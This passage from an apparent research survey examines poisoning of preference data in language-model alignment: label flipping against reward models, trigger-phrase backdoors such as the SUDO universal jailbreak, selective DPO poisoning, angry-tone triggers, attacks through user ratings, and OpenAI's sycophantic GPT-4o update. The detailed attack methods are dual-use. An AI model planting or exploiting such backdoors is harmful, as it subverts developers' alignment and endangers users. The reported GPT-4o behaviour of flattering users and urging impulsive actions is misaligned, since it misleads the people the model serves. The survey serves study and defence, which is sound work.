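Σ dᵢyᵢ = Σ dᵢσ(gapᵢ).

Here dᵢ is how much more of the feature the first answer in pair *i* has than the second, yᵢ is 1 if the first answer won and 0 if it lost, and gapᵢ is the difference between their scores. The labels appear only on the left-hand side, which adds them up into one total per feature. Two sets of flips that change these totals by the same amount therefore produce the same reward model.

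The longer answer is listed first in each pair. Flipping a five-unit pair in favour of the longer answer adds 5 to the length total, while flipping a one-unit pair adds only 1. An attacker can therefore add 125 to the total with 25 five-unit flips or 125 one-unit flips. The table gives the trained weights for both attacks and for random flips. The figures for random flips assume that the flips fall in average proportions.

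| Labels flipped | Weight on length | Weight on safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.20 | 1.39 |
| 25 at random from all pairs | −0.19 | 1.30 |
| 125 at random from all pairs | −0.14 | 0.97 |
| 25 at random from pairs where the shorter answer won | −0.07 | 1.39 |
| 125 one-unit pairs where the shorter answer won | +0.19 | 1.39 |
| 25 five-unit pairs where the shorter answer won | +0.19 | 1.39 |

With 25 chosen flips, or 2.5% of the data, the attacker turns the preference for short answers into an equally strong preference for long ones. Five times as many random flips don't reverse the preference, but they do a lot of damage to the safety weight. Most random flips hit pairs unrelated to length, and some of the others turn a vote for the longer answer into a vote for the shorter one. The row with 25 flips drawn from pairs where the shorter answer won corresponds to the random choice that Wang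 and colleagues compared with RankPoison. Those flips also have far less effect than flipping the pairs with the largest differences.

Real pairs usually differ in several features at once, so a flip that rewards length may also reward something unsafe. RankPoison avoids such pairs. But the equation shows that the attacker could also let the side effects cancel out. If one flip lowers the safety total by 1 and another raises it by 1, the total is unchanged.

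### The cheapest set of flips

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, turned this observation into a method for making existing attacks cheaper. Their attacker is an annotator who can set labels but cannot alter prompts or answers. Suppose a known attack changes the labels from yᵢ to yᵢ′. The cheaper attack changes each label by some amount ζᵢ, chosen to

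minimise Σ |ζᵢ| subject to Σ dᵢζᵢ = Σ dᵢ(yᵢ′ − yᵢ) for every feature,

with every label staying between 0 and 1. This is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves reliably. It has one equation for each feature and one unknown for each pair, which makes two equations and 1,000 unknowns in the toy example. The more the pairs outnumber the features, the more freedom the attacker has to find a cheaper set. In tests on synthetic data, savings appeared once there were about five times as many pairs as features. Kusaka and colleagues also proved that adding features to a reward model never makes the attack cheaper, provided that the features stay fixed during training.

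The language models in their experiments have between 3,072 and 5,120 features. Kusaka and colleagues took the 5% of labels that RankPoison would flip, looked for a cheaper set and trained the models with DPO:

- On Anthropic's data (160,800 pairs), the method cut the number of flips by 20–30%.
- On a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with 73,907 pairs, it cut the number by 8–13%.
- On a dataset of 3,820 pairs, a fifth of which they set aside for testing, it saved nothing, since every model had more features than there were pairs left for training.

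At best this reduces about 8,000 flips on Anthropic's data to about 5,600. The attacks with fewer flips were also weaker on that dataset. For example, RankPoison made the answers of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini 55% longer, but the version with fewer flips made them only 27% longer. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the reduced attacks lost little or no effect. So RankPoison's crude rule was only somewhat wasteful. The experiments add evidence that label flipping works with DPO and with somewhat newer models than LLaMA-7B, though the largest model Kusaka and colleagues trained had only 13 billion parameters.

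A prolific worker might submit 5,600 labels during a project, but to choose them this way they would need everyone else's labels and the model's internal representation of every answer. They would also have to label every selected pair themselves. The theory also assumes that the attacker can shift a label by a fraction and that training reaches the exact optimum. Kusaka and colleagues acknowledge these idealisations. Their lower bound is perhaps more useful to a developer than to an attacker because, under the theory's assumptions, a given change to the reward model is impossible with fewer flips.

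*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) defines a similar problem in terms of the language model itself. The attacker tries to bring a model trained with DPO within a set distance of a target model by flipping as few labels as possible. In one variant, the attacker can flip at most K labels, which is closer to the situation of an evaluator with a limited workload.

### How many pairs an attacker has to add

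Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out how many *new* pairs it takes to force a model towards a target. The core of the argument is a limit on what one added pair can do. Suppose the attacker has a target reward model in mind, and that it gives the two answers in an added pair a score gap of x in favour of the attacker's choice. Once training reaches the target, the error on this pair is 1 − σ(x), and its pull in the direction of the target weights is

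x × (1 − σ(x)) = x / (1 + e^x).

This is at most 0.278, reached when x is about 1.28. A pair with a small gap has little to do with the target. If the gap is large, the target model already predicts the false label with confidence, so the pair no longer pulls on the weights. Honest pairs pull the weights away from the target, and the attacker has to add enough pairs to balance them. The minimum number of added pairs is therefore the honest data's total pull divided by 0.278.

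In the toy example, the honest labels pull away from the attacker's weights with a strength of 0.1925 × 125 = 24.1. An attacker needs at least 87 added pairs to balance this, compared with 25 flips. Flipping takes fewer labels because each flip removes an honest label as well as creating a false one. Evaluators who write their own prompts can produce as many relevant pairs as they like, but they need the larger number because their pairs add to other people's labels rather than replacing them.

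Nika and colleagues also derived general formulas that do not depend on the details of the honest data. For RLHF, the number of added pairs that guarantees success grows in proportion to the number of honest pairs. For a target whose weight vector has length 1, the guarantee requires about seven times as many added pairs as honest ones, whereas the experiments above needed only a few per cent.

For DPO, they found a minimum number of pairs that increases with the square of the distance between the target and the starting model. They take this to suggest that DPO is harder than RLHF to pull far from the starting model. But the formula subtracts the number of honest pairs, so with a large dataset the minimum can fall below zero and rule nothing out. The result is a reason to expect some difference between the methods, but it doesn't measure that difference.

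This attacker is even more powerful than the one in *Best-of-Venom*. They know everything about the training process and can write a pair of answers that differ in whatever features they choose. Ordinary evaluators have nowhere near this much knowledge or control, so the results are best read as limits on what the strongest possible attacker could do.

### An evaluator with a simple rule

An evaluator without these powers could still copy the idea behind RankPoison by choosing the longer answer whenever two answers look equally safe. If an evaluator in the toy example does this with a random tenth of the pairs, they will reverse about 20 one-unit pairs and 3 five-unit pairs, which adds about 34 to the length total. The weight on length moves from −0.20 to −0.09, so the preference for short answers remains but is about half as strong.

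Removing the preference entirely means adding 63 to the total. An attacker who can choose from all 1,000 pairs needs 13 flips, or 1.3% of the data. The evaluator with the simple rule needs to label about 18% of the data and reverses about 42 of those labels. The exact ratio depends on the numbers in the example, but the evaluator needs more flips regardless, because someone who takes pairs as they come has to use many weak flips where the researchers' attackers used a few strong ones.

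The poisoning rates in these studies are therefore shares of the labels, not of the workforce. When Wang and colleagues flip 5% of the labels, they pick the most effective 5% from all the evaluators' work. If 5% of the evaluators were malicious and received their tasks at random, they would have much less influence on the length of the model's answers.

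## Attacks that hide behind a trigger phrase

Attackers can end their prompts with a trigger phrase that nobody else types. All the labels on prompts with that phrase are then theirs, however small their share of the whole dataset. This lets them teach the model a second set of preferences that applies only when the phrase appears, then use the phrase once the model is released.

A small change to the toy reward model from the previous section shows how the two sets of preferences fit together. Suppose the model scores an answer as

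r = w × safety + v × safety × t,

where t is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Honest evaluators choose the safer answer 80% of the time, which gives w = ln 4 = 1.39. The attacker has the same tastes but always clicks the answer they judge worse, so on triggered prompts the safer answer wins only 20% of the time. The best score gap on those prompts is −1.39, which makes v equal to −2.77.

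On ordinary prompts t is 0 and the second term vanishes, so a developer who tests the reward model only on them finds nothing wrong. Training on 10 triggered pairs would lead to the same optimum as training on 1,000. In practice the number does matter, because developers go through the data only once or a few times, and 10 pairs may not move v very far.

The attacker has to be able to write prompts, which rules out the contractors who review other people's ChatGPT conversations.

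### Reversing the reward model

Rando and Tramèr tested whether adding one word to a prompt could make a model comply with any harmful request. They called this attack a universal jailbreak backdoor and used the trigger SUDO, after the command that gives a user administrator powers on Unix computers. The attacker is an annotator in a pipeline like Anthropic's. They write harmful prompts, add the trigger, receive two answers that they cannot edit, and label the more harmful answer as the less harmful one. The attacker also wants the model to stay safe when the trigger is absent, so that nobody notices the backdoor.

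Collecting new feedback would have been too expensive, so Rando and Tramèr used about 42,500 existing pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data and poisoned up to 10% of them. They picked these pairs at random, added the trigger to the end of each one's prompt and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. They then trained reward models from Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B). The table shows how often each reward model gave the higher score to the answer people had judged safer, on about 2,200 test pairs.

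| Pairs poisoned | 7B, ordinary prompts | 7B, with trigger | 13B, ordinary prompts | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% (212 pairs) | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% (about 2,130 pairs) | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

A 7B reward model that reversed all its preferences would score 100 − 73.3 = 26.7% with the trigger. Poisoning 212 pairs moved accuracy with the trigger about two thirds of the way to that score, and poisoning 5% moved it almost all the way. Accuracy on ordinary prompts never fell below that of the clean 7B model. The errors also grew larger as the poisoning rate rose. At high rates, the more strongly the model preferred the safe answer without the trigger, the more strongly it tended to prefer the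 harmful one with it.

Careful selection of pairs helped the attacker much less than it does in attacks without a trigger. Rando and Tramèr tried poisoning only the pairs with the widest gap in harmfulness. This worked less well than random selection at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, where the 7B model's accuracy on triggered prompts was 49.1%, but better at 3%, where accuracy was 29.0%. The choice of trigger made little difference, and even a single dollar sign worked. So an evaluator could corrupt the reward model with 212 labels without seeing anyone else's data.

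*BadGPT* had put a trigger into a reward model earlier in 2023, but it assumes a malicious supplier who controls the entire training process. Rando and Tramèr assume a much weaker attacker. They also released their poisoned models for further study, and entrants in a later competition searched for secret triggers in newly trained models.

### Why the language model resisted

A corrupted reward model harms users only if the language model learns from it. Rando and Tramèr used the poisoned 7B reward models to train 7B and 13B language models with PPO, then gave each one 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. A clean reward model scored the answers. At both sizes, the backdoor appeared only when they had poisoned at least 5% of the pairs, and it was stronger at 10%. Backdooring the language model therefore took about ten times as many poisoned pairs as corrupting the reward model.

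Poisoning 3% of the feedback was enough in two cases. In the first, PPO ran over the prompts twice, although the resulting backdoor was weaker than the one from a single pass with 5% poisoned. In the second, the attacker poisoned only conversations about murder, and the backdoor worked on prompts about murder but carried over poorly to other harmful subjects.

The main obstacle is that during PPO the language model has to write a harmful answer itself before the reward model can give it a high score. Suppose a fine-tuned model complies with one harmful request in 50, and PPO takes one answer per prompt. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the 212 triggered prompts produce about four harmful answers per pass. A rate of 5% produces about 43.

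The reward for those answers is also less reliable at low poisoning rates. With 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, the 7B reward model scored the harmful answer higher in only 57.5% of triggered test pairs, compared with 71.8% when 5% were poisoned. At the lower rate, some of the four harmful answers would probably score lower than a refusal. The model being trained is also rewarded for harmless answers on nearly all the other prompts, and it may well carry that behaviour over to triggered prompts.

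In the experiment with two passes, the language model was trained on about 2,550 triggered prompts at a 3% poisoning rate, more than the 2,130 in one pass at 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts in training. A likely reason is that the reward model trained at 3% had reversed its preferences less completely.

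They also suggest that RLHF resists poisoning because it already copes with honest evaluators who often disagree. This explanation fits their results less well, because disagreement between evaluators affects the reward model first, and the reward model was the part that was easy to poison.

Rando and Tramèr also used the poisoned data for supervised fine-tuning, where the model learned to imitate the chosen answers, including the harmful ones after the trigger. They did this for simplicity and state in a footnote that the attack also works with clean fine-tuning data, but more recent experiments cast doubt on whether that is true in general.

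Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned the stages separately. They used Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B and 8B), with an ordinary-sounding sentence as the trigger. Their fine-tuning data contained 4,500 examples of refusals, and poisoning 2% of these (90 examples) made the fine-tuned model comply with over 90% of triggered harmful requests. They then ran PPO:

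- With poisoned fine-tuning data and a clean reward model, PPO reduced the attack's success to near zero.
- With clean fine-tuning data and a poisoned reward model, the attack also had almost no success, even with 5% of the preference pairs poisoned.
- With both poisoned, the attack worked on the larger models. On Llama 3 8B, poisoning just 0.5% of the refusals was enough to make triggered answers clearly more harmful when combined with 5% of the preference pairs.

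The effect of a poisoned reward model depends heavily on how often the language model complied with triggered requests before training. In theory, optimal training multiplies the odds of complying by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is how much higher the reward model scores compliance than refusal and β is the strength of the penalty for drift. Sanderson and colleagues set β to 0.3, so a Δ of 1.39 would multiply the odds by about 100. A model that complied with one triggered request in 100,000 would then comply with one in 1,000, whereas a model that complied with one in ten would comply with more than nine in ten. Actual training would change the first model even less, because that model would probably never write a harmful answer that could be rewarded.

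With a weaker penalty, such as a β of 0.1, the factor would be about a million, and Anthropic used a far lower β still in 2022. Poisoning the reward model alone may therefore have failed partly because Sanderson and colleagues chose a strong penalty. In both studies, corruption passed from the reward model to the language model much more easily when the language model already produced some of the behaviour. Baumgärtner and colleagues found the same with praise for named companies.

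One evaluator can sometimes poison both stages without extra work. If a developer fine-tunes on the chosen answers from preference pairs, as Rando and Tramèr did, a single false label puts the harmful answer into both the fine-tuning data and the preference data. Two attackers who don't coordinate on a trigger would do worse. When Sanderson and colleagues used a different trigger in each stage, both triggers had at most a negligible effect after PPO.

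### Reused prompts and unchecked labels

Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer uses the same prompts for the reward model and for PPO. If the developer wrote new prompts for PPO, the reward model could still have reversed preferences on triggered prompts, but the language model would never be trained on such prompts, so the attack would not normally affect it.

The assumption comes from Anthropic's practice, but only about 27% of the prompts Anthropic used at this stage were reused. If 5% of the reused prompts contained a trigger, only about 1.4% of all the prompts would contain one. The number of prompts with a trigger would stay the same, so it is hard to say how much mixing in other prompts would weaken the attack.

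These attacks also assume that nobody checks the labels. A developer can't just remove harmful prompts from this kind of data, because crowdworkers are supposed to write them. But the developer could easily find a rare word that ends 2,130 prompts by counting words, particularly if all the prompts come from one account. A more natural phrase would be harder to spot. Having someone other than the writer label the prompts would defeat the basic attack even if nobody noticed the trigger, because honest labels would teach the reward model that the phrase changes nothing.

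A lone worker in Anthropic's project might have been able to poison 5% of the harmlessness data, a rate Rando and Tramèr call possibly impractical. That 5% is 2,130 pairs, only about 1.3% of all 162,000, and the most prolific workers had each contributed an average of 4% of all the data when Anthropic first reviewed them. At about four pairs per conversation, the attack would take around 530 conversations. The worker would have to choose the harmlessness task often and avoid suspicion throughout.

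The simulated models would have raised suspicion for other reasons. At a 10% poisoning rate, several of the printed replies to ordinary prompts are just three dots. A clean reward model can rate such a reply as harmless, but a user would immediately see that something was wrong. Even the unpoisoned models sometimes replied "Sorry, what?" to a harmful request. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their training was brittle and often produced poor text, so the 5% figure may not carry over to a well-built chatbot.

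The simulation also leaves out one advantage of a real evaluator, who can try different prompts on the model under attack until one produces both a refusal and a very harmful answer. Rando and Tramèr had to use prompts and answers collected years earlier from Anthropic's models.

### Training on the pairs directly

DPO has no reward model, so neither of the obstacles above applies. The language model trains on the harmful answer in the pair, even if it would never have written that answer itself. It also trains on the triggered prompts, so the attack no longer depends on the developer reusing them.

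Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with DPO in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, using the same Anthropic data and the same method of adding a trigger and swapping the labels. They found that poisoning 0.5% of the pairs is enough, compared with the 4–5% that PPO needs, but this applies only when the attacker chooses which pairs to poison.

To select them, the attacker first trains a model with DPO on clean data. For each pair, they compute how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one:

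β log[p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)] − β log[p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)].

The attacker poisons the pairs with the highest values. The clean model has learned these preferences most firmly, so reversing them produces the largest errors and corrections during training.

GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers to triggered prompts from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). After five passes through the data, Llama 2 7B's answers averaged 2.26 with a random 0.5% of the pairs poisoned and 3.42 with a selected 0.5%. Poisoning a random 4% gave 3.43, so selection achieved about the same effect with one-eighth as many pairs. But after two passes, the selected 0.5% gave only 2.09, barely more than the 1.99 from a random 0.5%.

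*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), the preprint of the same study, also includes results for Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma 7B. The table shows how much lower a clean reward model scored the answers when the prompt contained the trigger, after five passes. Higher numbers mean a stronger backdoor.

| Pairs poisoned | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, random | 0.08 | 0.14 | −0.12 |
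| 0.5%, selected | 2.46 | 1.62 | 2.49 |
| 1%, random | 0.36 | 0.58 | 1.80 |
| 1%, selected | 2.95 | 4.57 | 5.00 |
| 4%, random | 3.02 | 3.01 | 5.25 |
| 5%, random | 4.26 | 3.57 | 6.27 |

On Mistral and Gemma, poisoning a selected 0.5% of the data had about half the effect of poisoning a random 4%. On all three models, the effect of poisoning a selected 1% came close to or exceeded that of a random 4%, so 1% is a safer estimate of how much selected data is needed to roughly match it.

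A lone evaluator couldn't make this selection, because it requires everyone's pairs and a model trained on them. Nor could the evaluator rely on a ranking from another model. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% most influential pairs, but Llama 2's most influential pairs hardly overlapped with theirs.

When the poisoned pairs were chosen at random, Pathmanathan and colleagues found DPO no easier to poison than PPO, with both requiring about 4–5% of the data. The two methods differ when the attacker selects the pairs. Rando and Tramèr had tried a similar attack on PPO, selecting pairs by the gap between the reward model's scores, and gained little. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages protect it. A well-chosen pair can increase the reward model's error, but it can't directly make the language model more likely to give a particular harmful answer.

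Results from Sanderson and colleagues suggest that DPO is more vulnerable to random poisoning as well. With clean fine-tuning data and one pass of DPO on Qwen3 1.7B, poisoning a random 1.5% of the pairs made the attack succeed on 92.8% of triggered requests, and poisoning 2% made it succeed on all of them. In the same set of experiments, poisoning 5% of the reward model's pairs had almost no effect. Sanderson and colleagues updated all the model's parameters during DPO, while Pathmanathan and colleagues trained only a small set of added ones, which may be why the earlier study needed more poisoned data.

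Attackers needed even less poisoned preference data when they also poisoned the fine-tuning data. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs raised the attack's success rate to 100%. Poisoning only the refusals, even 4% of them, had no effect if clean DPO followed. Some developers run DPO and then PPO. In that order, a clean DPO stage largely removed a backdoor planted during fine-tuning before PPO could strengthen it. A backdoor planted during DPO survived into PPO if the reward model was also poisoned.

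DPO doesn't guarantee that the model will write what the attacker wants, though. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an attempt to make Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5 7B express negative views of AI whenever a prompt was about AI. The setup was adapted from *PoisonBench* (2024), which tests poisoning that leaves the fine-tuning data clean. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, the models learned the false preference between the two answers in a pair, but this preference only partly carried over to the answers they wrote for new prompts.

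A possible reason is that DPO compares the two answers and doesn't require either to become likely. Suppose training halves the probability of the attacker's chosen answer and divides the rejected answer's by 100. With β at 0.1, the gap between their DPO scores still moves by 0.1 × ln 50 = 0.39 in the attacker's favour. The loss falls even though the chosen answer has become less likely, and the lost probability may go to harmless answers outside the pair.

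Pathmanathan and colleagues also measured how much the trigger helps the attack. To make Mistral 7B harmful in general, without a trigger, they had to poison about 25% of the pairs even when they selected them carefully, which had about the same effect as poisoning a random 50%. Random poisoning with a trigger worked better than selected poisoning without one, which supports the argument that an attacker gains most by avoiding everyone else's labels.

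### Wording as a trigger

Developers can find a fixed trigger string by searching for repetition, and it works only for people who know it. An attacker who wants the backdoor to affect ordinary users could instead make the trigger a kind of wording that some of them use naturally.

*AdvBDGen* (2024) used a language model to write a different version of the trigger for each prompt. It also included similar rewordings with the correct labels, so that the model being trained would learn which wordings counted as the trigger.

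Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, used anger as the trigger. They wanted the model to give harmful answers when a user made a violent request in an angry tone, and to behave normally otherwise. They had GPT-4.1 write more than 5,000 angry sentences on subjects from work and politics to sport, and kept 560 for testing. Three people checked a sample and judged that about 97% of those sentences expressed anger.

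The attacker can use only a limited number of sentences, so the chosen ones should represent the rest. Dutta and colleagues converted each sentence into the model's internal numerical representation and reduced it to the ten dimensions that varied most. They grouped similar sentences and took the one nearest the centre of each group. They then added these sentences to violent prompts from Anthropic's data and swapped the labels. At a poisoning rate of 1% they used 100 sentences, and at 10% they used 2,000, so each sentence appeared only a few times.

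The table gives the share of harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B after DPO, as judged by GPT-4.1.

| Pairs poisoned | Trigger used in training | Violent requests with a trigger from training | Violent requests with new angry sentences | Normal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | SUDO | 71.0% | 47.8% | 23.5% |
| 1% | 100 random angry sentences | 66.6% | 62.4% | 23.6% |
| 1% | 100 representative sentences | 69.3% | 71.7% | 23.7% |
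| 10% | SUDO | 87.4% | 51.2% | 28.0% |
| 10% | 2,000 random angry sentences | 82.6% | 63.4% | 28.1% |
| 10% | 2,000 representative sentences | 86.1% | 85.6% | 28.1% |

The backdoor responded to anger in general, including angry sentences on subjects that the training sentences didn't cover. But the model trained on SUDO, with no anger trigger, also gave harmful answers to about half of the angry requests. The gain from training on representative angry sentences is therefore better measured as 24 points at 1% and 34 points at 10%. The models weren't very safe even without a trigger, and gave harmful answers to about a quarter of normal prompts.

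The random sentences, which an evaluator could use without the numerical analysis, produced most of the gain at 1%, or about 425 pairs. Evaluators could write angry sentences themselves, and a reviewer would have little reason to find them strange in data where people are trying to provoke the model. Adding representative sentences raised a standard measure of how improbable the text was by 2.7%, while adding SUDO raised it by 59%.

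If the trigger is natural wording, however, the attacker is no longer the only person labelling prompts that contain it. Honest crowdworkers also write angry and violent prompts, and their labels favour the safe answer. An attacker who chose a very common tone would again have to compete with the honest majority. The best trigger is a combination that users write often enough for it to be useful but that rarely appears in the training data.

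Six existing defences did little against the angry trigger on a small Llama model. The most effective, which averages the parameters of several models, reduced the attack's success rate on new angry sentences from 75.8% to 53.2%.

Dutta and colleagues also tried PPO. With 1% of the pairs poisoned, Llama 3.2 3B gave harmful answers to 65.5% of violent requests when the requests included new angry sentences. The 1% is far below Rando and Tramèr's 5%, but the attack covers only violent requests, and narrow attacks also needed less poison in the earlier study. Dutta and colleagues also used poisoned data in supervised fine-tuning, which Sanderson and colleagues found to be decisive for PPO.

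### Newer and larger models

The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the largest in the 2026 experiments had 8 billion. Within this range, larger models were no safer. Rando and Tramèr needed to poison 5% of the pairs for both the 7B and the 13B model. In the PPO experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, was the only one that resisted completely, even with 10% of the reward model's pairs poisoned. A very small model may be unable to retain the backdoor through PPO, but this is weak evidence about models many times larger than 13B. All these studies also varied the poisoning rate within a dataset of fixed size, so they cannot show whether a larger dataset would require more poisoned pairs or the same number.

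Newer training methods also limit where an evaluator's labels affect the model. For tasks such as mathematics, developers can reward a model when a program confirms that its answer is correct. Sanderson and colleagues note that this leaves no preference labels to poison. An attacker who can add training tasks may still be able to poison the model, and *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes planting a jailbreak trigger by mixing specially built examples into this training.

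## Attacks through ordinary user feedback

The weakest attacker in this research is an ordinary chatbot user, who can write prompts and press thumbs-up or thumbs-down but can't edit the model's answers or see anyone else's ratings. Hilel and colleagues list three reasons developers have considered such feedback safe. The ratings of many honest users should dilute those of one dishonest user. Preference training supposedly changes a model's tone, style and willingness to refuse, but not what it knows. And users can only rate what the model writes, so they should only be able to reinforce what it already does.

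To test these assumptions, they attacked Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it for one pass with KTO, the method that learns from single ratings. The basic experiment used 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and stood in for honest users' ratings.

### Users who cannot write the answers

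The attacker wants the model to treat a "wag", an invented animal from the African jungle, as real. The model would never mention a wag unprompted, so the attacker writes a prompt that contains a false answer and a harmless one and asks the model to pick between them at random. The attacker presses thumbs-up if the model gives the false answer, and can press thumbs-down if it gives the harmless one.

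A short calculation shows why the choice should be random. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability p and the harmless one with probability 1 − p. At the start of training, a thumbs-up on the false answer shifts the log-odds between the two in proportion to 1 − p, and a thumbs-down on the harmless answer shifts them the same way in proportion to p. The first case occurs with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so the average push per prompt is

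p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p).

The push is largest, at 0.5, when the model gives the false answer half the time (p = ½). If the model gives the false answer only 2% of the time, the push is 0.04. If it always gives the false answer, the push is zero, because training cannot make that answer more likely on that prompt.

On a 2026 conference poster, Hilel and colleagues report that Zephyr gave the false answer 68% of the time, Qwen 2.5 47% and GPT-5 43%. These rates are close enough to an even split that, by the formula above, each gives at least 87% of the maximum push. The GPT-5 figure shows that a much newer model will go along with the prompt, but not that the ratings would change GPT-5.

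The attacker also needs what the model learns to carry over to normal conversations, since nobody else will type such an odd prompt. In a second version of the attack, the attacker ends the prompt with the ordinary question "What is a wag?" so that training links the false answer to that question.

Hilel and colleagues then gave the trained model questions with two possible answers, one false and one harmless. Before training, it favoured the false answer on 5% of them. The basic attack raised this to 51%, and the version with the added question to 65%. When the attacker could write false answers directly into the training data, the figure was 97%. Limiting users to prompts and ratings therefore weakened the attack but didn't prevent it. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60%, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed the attack.

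### Whether the model learns facts or only style

In the two-answer test, an attack succeeds on a question if the model assigns the false answer a higher probability than the harmless one. The model doesn't have to write either answer, so the test is easier to pass than it sounds. Suppose that, before training, the model would give the harmless answer once in 100,000 replies and the false one once in a million. If training raises the false answer to once in 10,000, the attack counts as successful, although someone who asks the question will almost never see the false answer.

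When the model answered freely, it rarely stated the invented facts, even at high poisoning rates. The poster reports success rates of 11% for the invented animal and 8% for false financial news after training on a large volume of data, compared with 65% and 86.7% in the two-answer test.

These results only partly refute the assumption that preference training changes style alone. The ratings did make false statements more probable relative to true ones, but the model mentioned the wag in only one answer out of nine, so it hadn't reliably learned about it. The damage might be greater when someone asks the model whether a claim they have read is true, because the false statement is already in the prompt. Hilel and colleagues did not test this directly.

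Insecure code was a more practical target. The attacker rewarded Python code that turns off the check that a website is genuine, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the connection. With 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned, the model favoured the insecure version 53% of the time, up from 0–3%. Hilel and colleagues report on their poster that the model also produced insecure code when it answered freely. They write in their paper that a few hundred poisoned ratings are enough, but their code experiment used 2,000.

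Insecure code will probably carry over to free answers more easily than invented animals, because the model already knows the insecure option and only has to add one setting to a program it would write anyway. To mention an invented animal such as the wag, it has to produce a whole sentence from nothing.

Hilel and colleagues ran most of these experiments with KTO. In the abstract of their revised study, they report that the effects persist under DPO, so developers can't assume that converting user feedback into pairs removes the risk.

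### Whether other users dilute the attack

Hilel and colleagues measured dilution with four false headlines, including one about the S&P 500 falling 9% in a day and one about Apple cancelling the iPhone 17. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 0 to 1,000 and the number of ordinary ones from 0 to 10,000. Training results vary by chance, so they repeated each combination 60 times per headline. The table shows how often the model favoured the false headline in the two-answer test.

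| Ordinary examples | No poisoned examples | 1,000 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 73% |

The starting rates are high because Zephyr is a weak model that often gets such questions wrong. With no poison, it favoured the false headline about 34% of the time overall. The attack is therefore better measured by the increase over the starting rate, which was 58 percentage points with 2,000 ordinary examples and 41 with 10,000. Five times as much ordinary data reduced the attack's effect by about 30%, far less than a developer might hope for.

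The ordinary examples were unlikely to have a larger effect because they came from general conversations, with few if any honest ratings on the attacked subject. That leaves the attacker in almost the same position as someone with a private trigger phrase. Zephyr had also already trained on UltraFeedback, and the researchers chose that dataset partly because they expected it to barely change the model. New ratings from real users would change the model more, and some of those users would ask about Apple.

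One person could submit 1,000 ratings over a few weeks, but those ratings made up 9% of the data in this experiment, and no single user supplies that share on a large public chatbot. Hilel and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one model, two invented things, four headlines and one coding flaw, and that commercial developers may already filter out such feedback. Anyone who looked would easily spot the prompts, because they contain the exact sentence that the user then rewards.

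### OpenAI's sycophantic update

User ratings can also make a model worse without an attack. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. The company finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

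The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. It believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

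For example, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.2 points higher. With equal weights, the frank answer leads by 0.1. If the developer doubles the weight on user ratings, the flattering answer leads by 0.1, even though the ratings themselves haven't changed. With β at 0.1, optimal training would then multiply the odds of flattery by about 2.7, instead of dividing them by 2.7 as it would with equal weights.

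It is hard to say how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. User ratings were also not new to its training. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, and said that this time it had focused too much on short-term feedback. There were also earlier signs of trouble. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that in March Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

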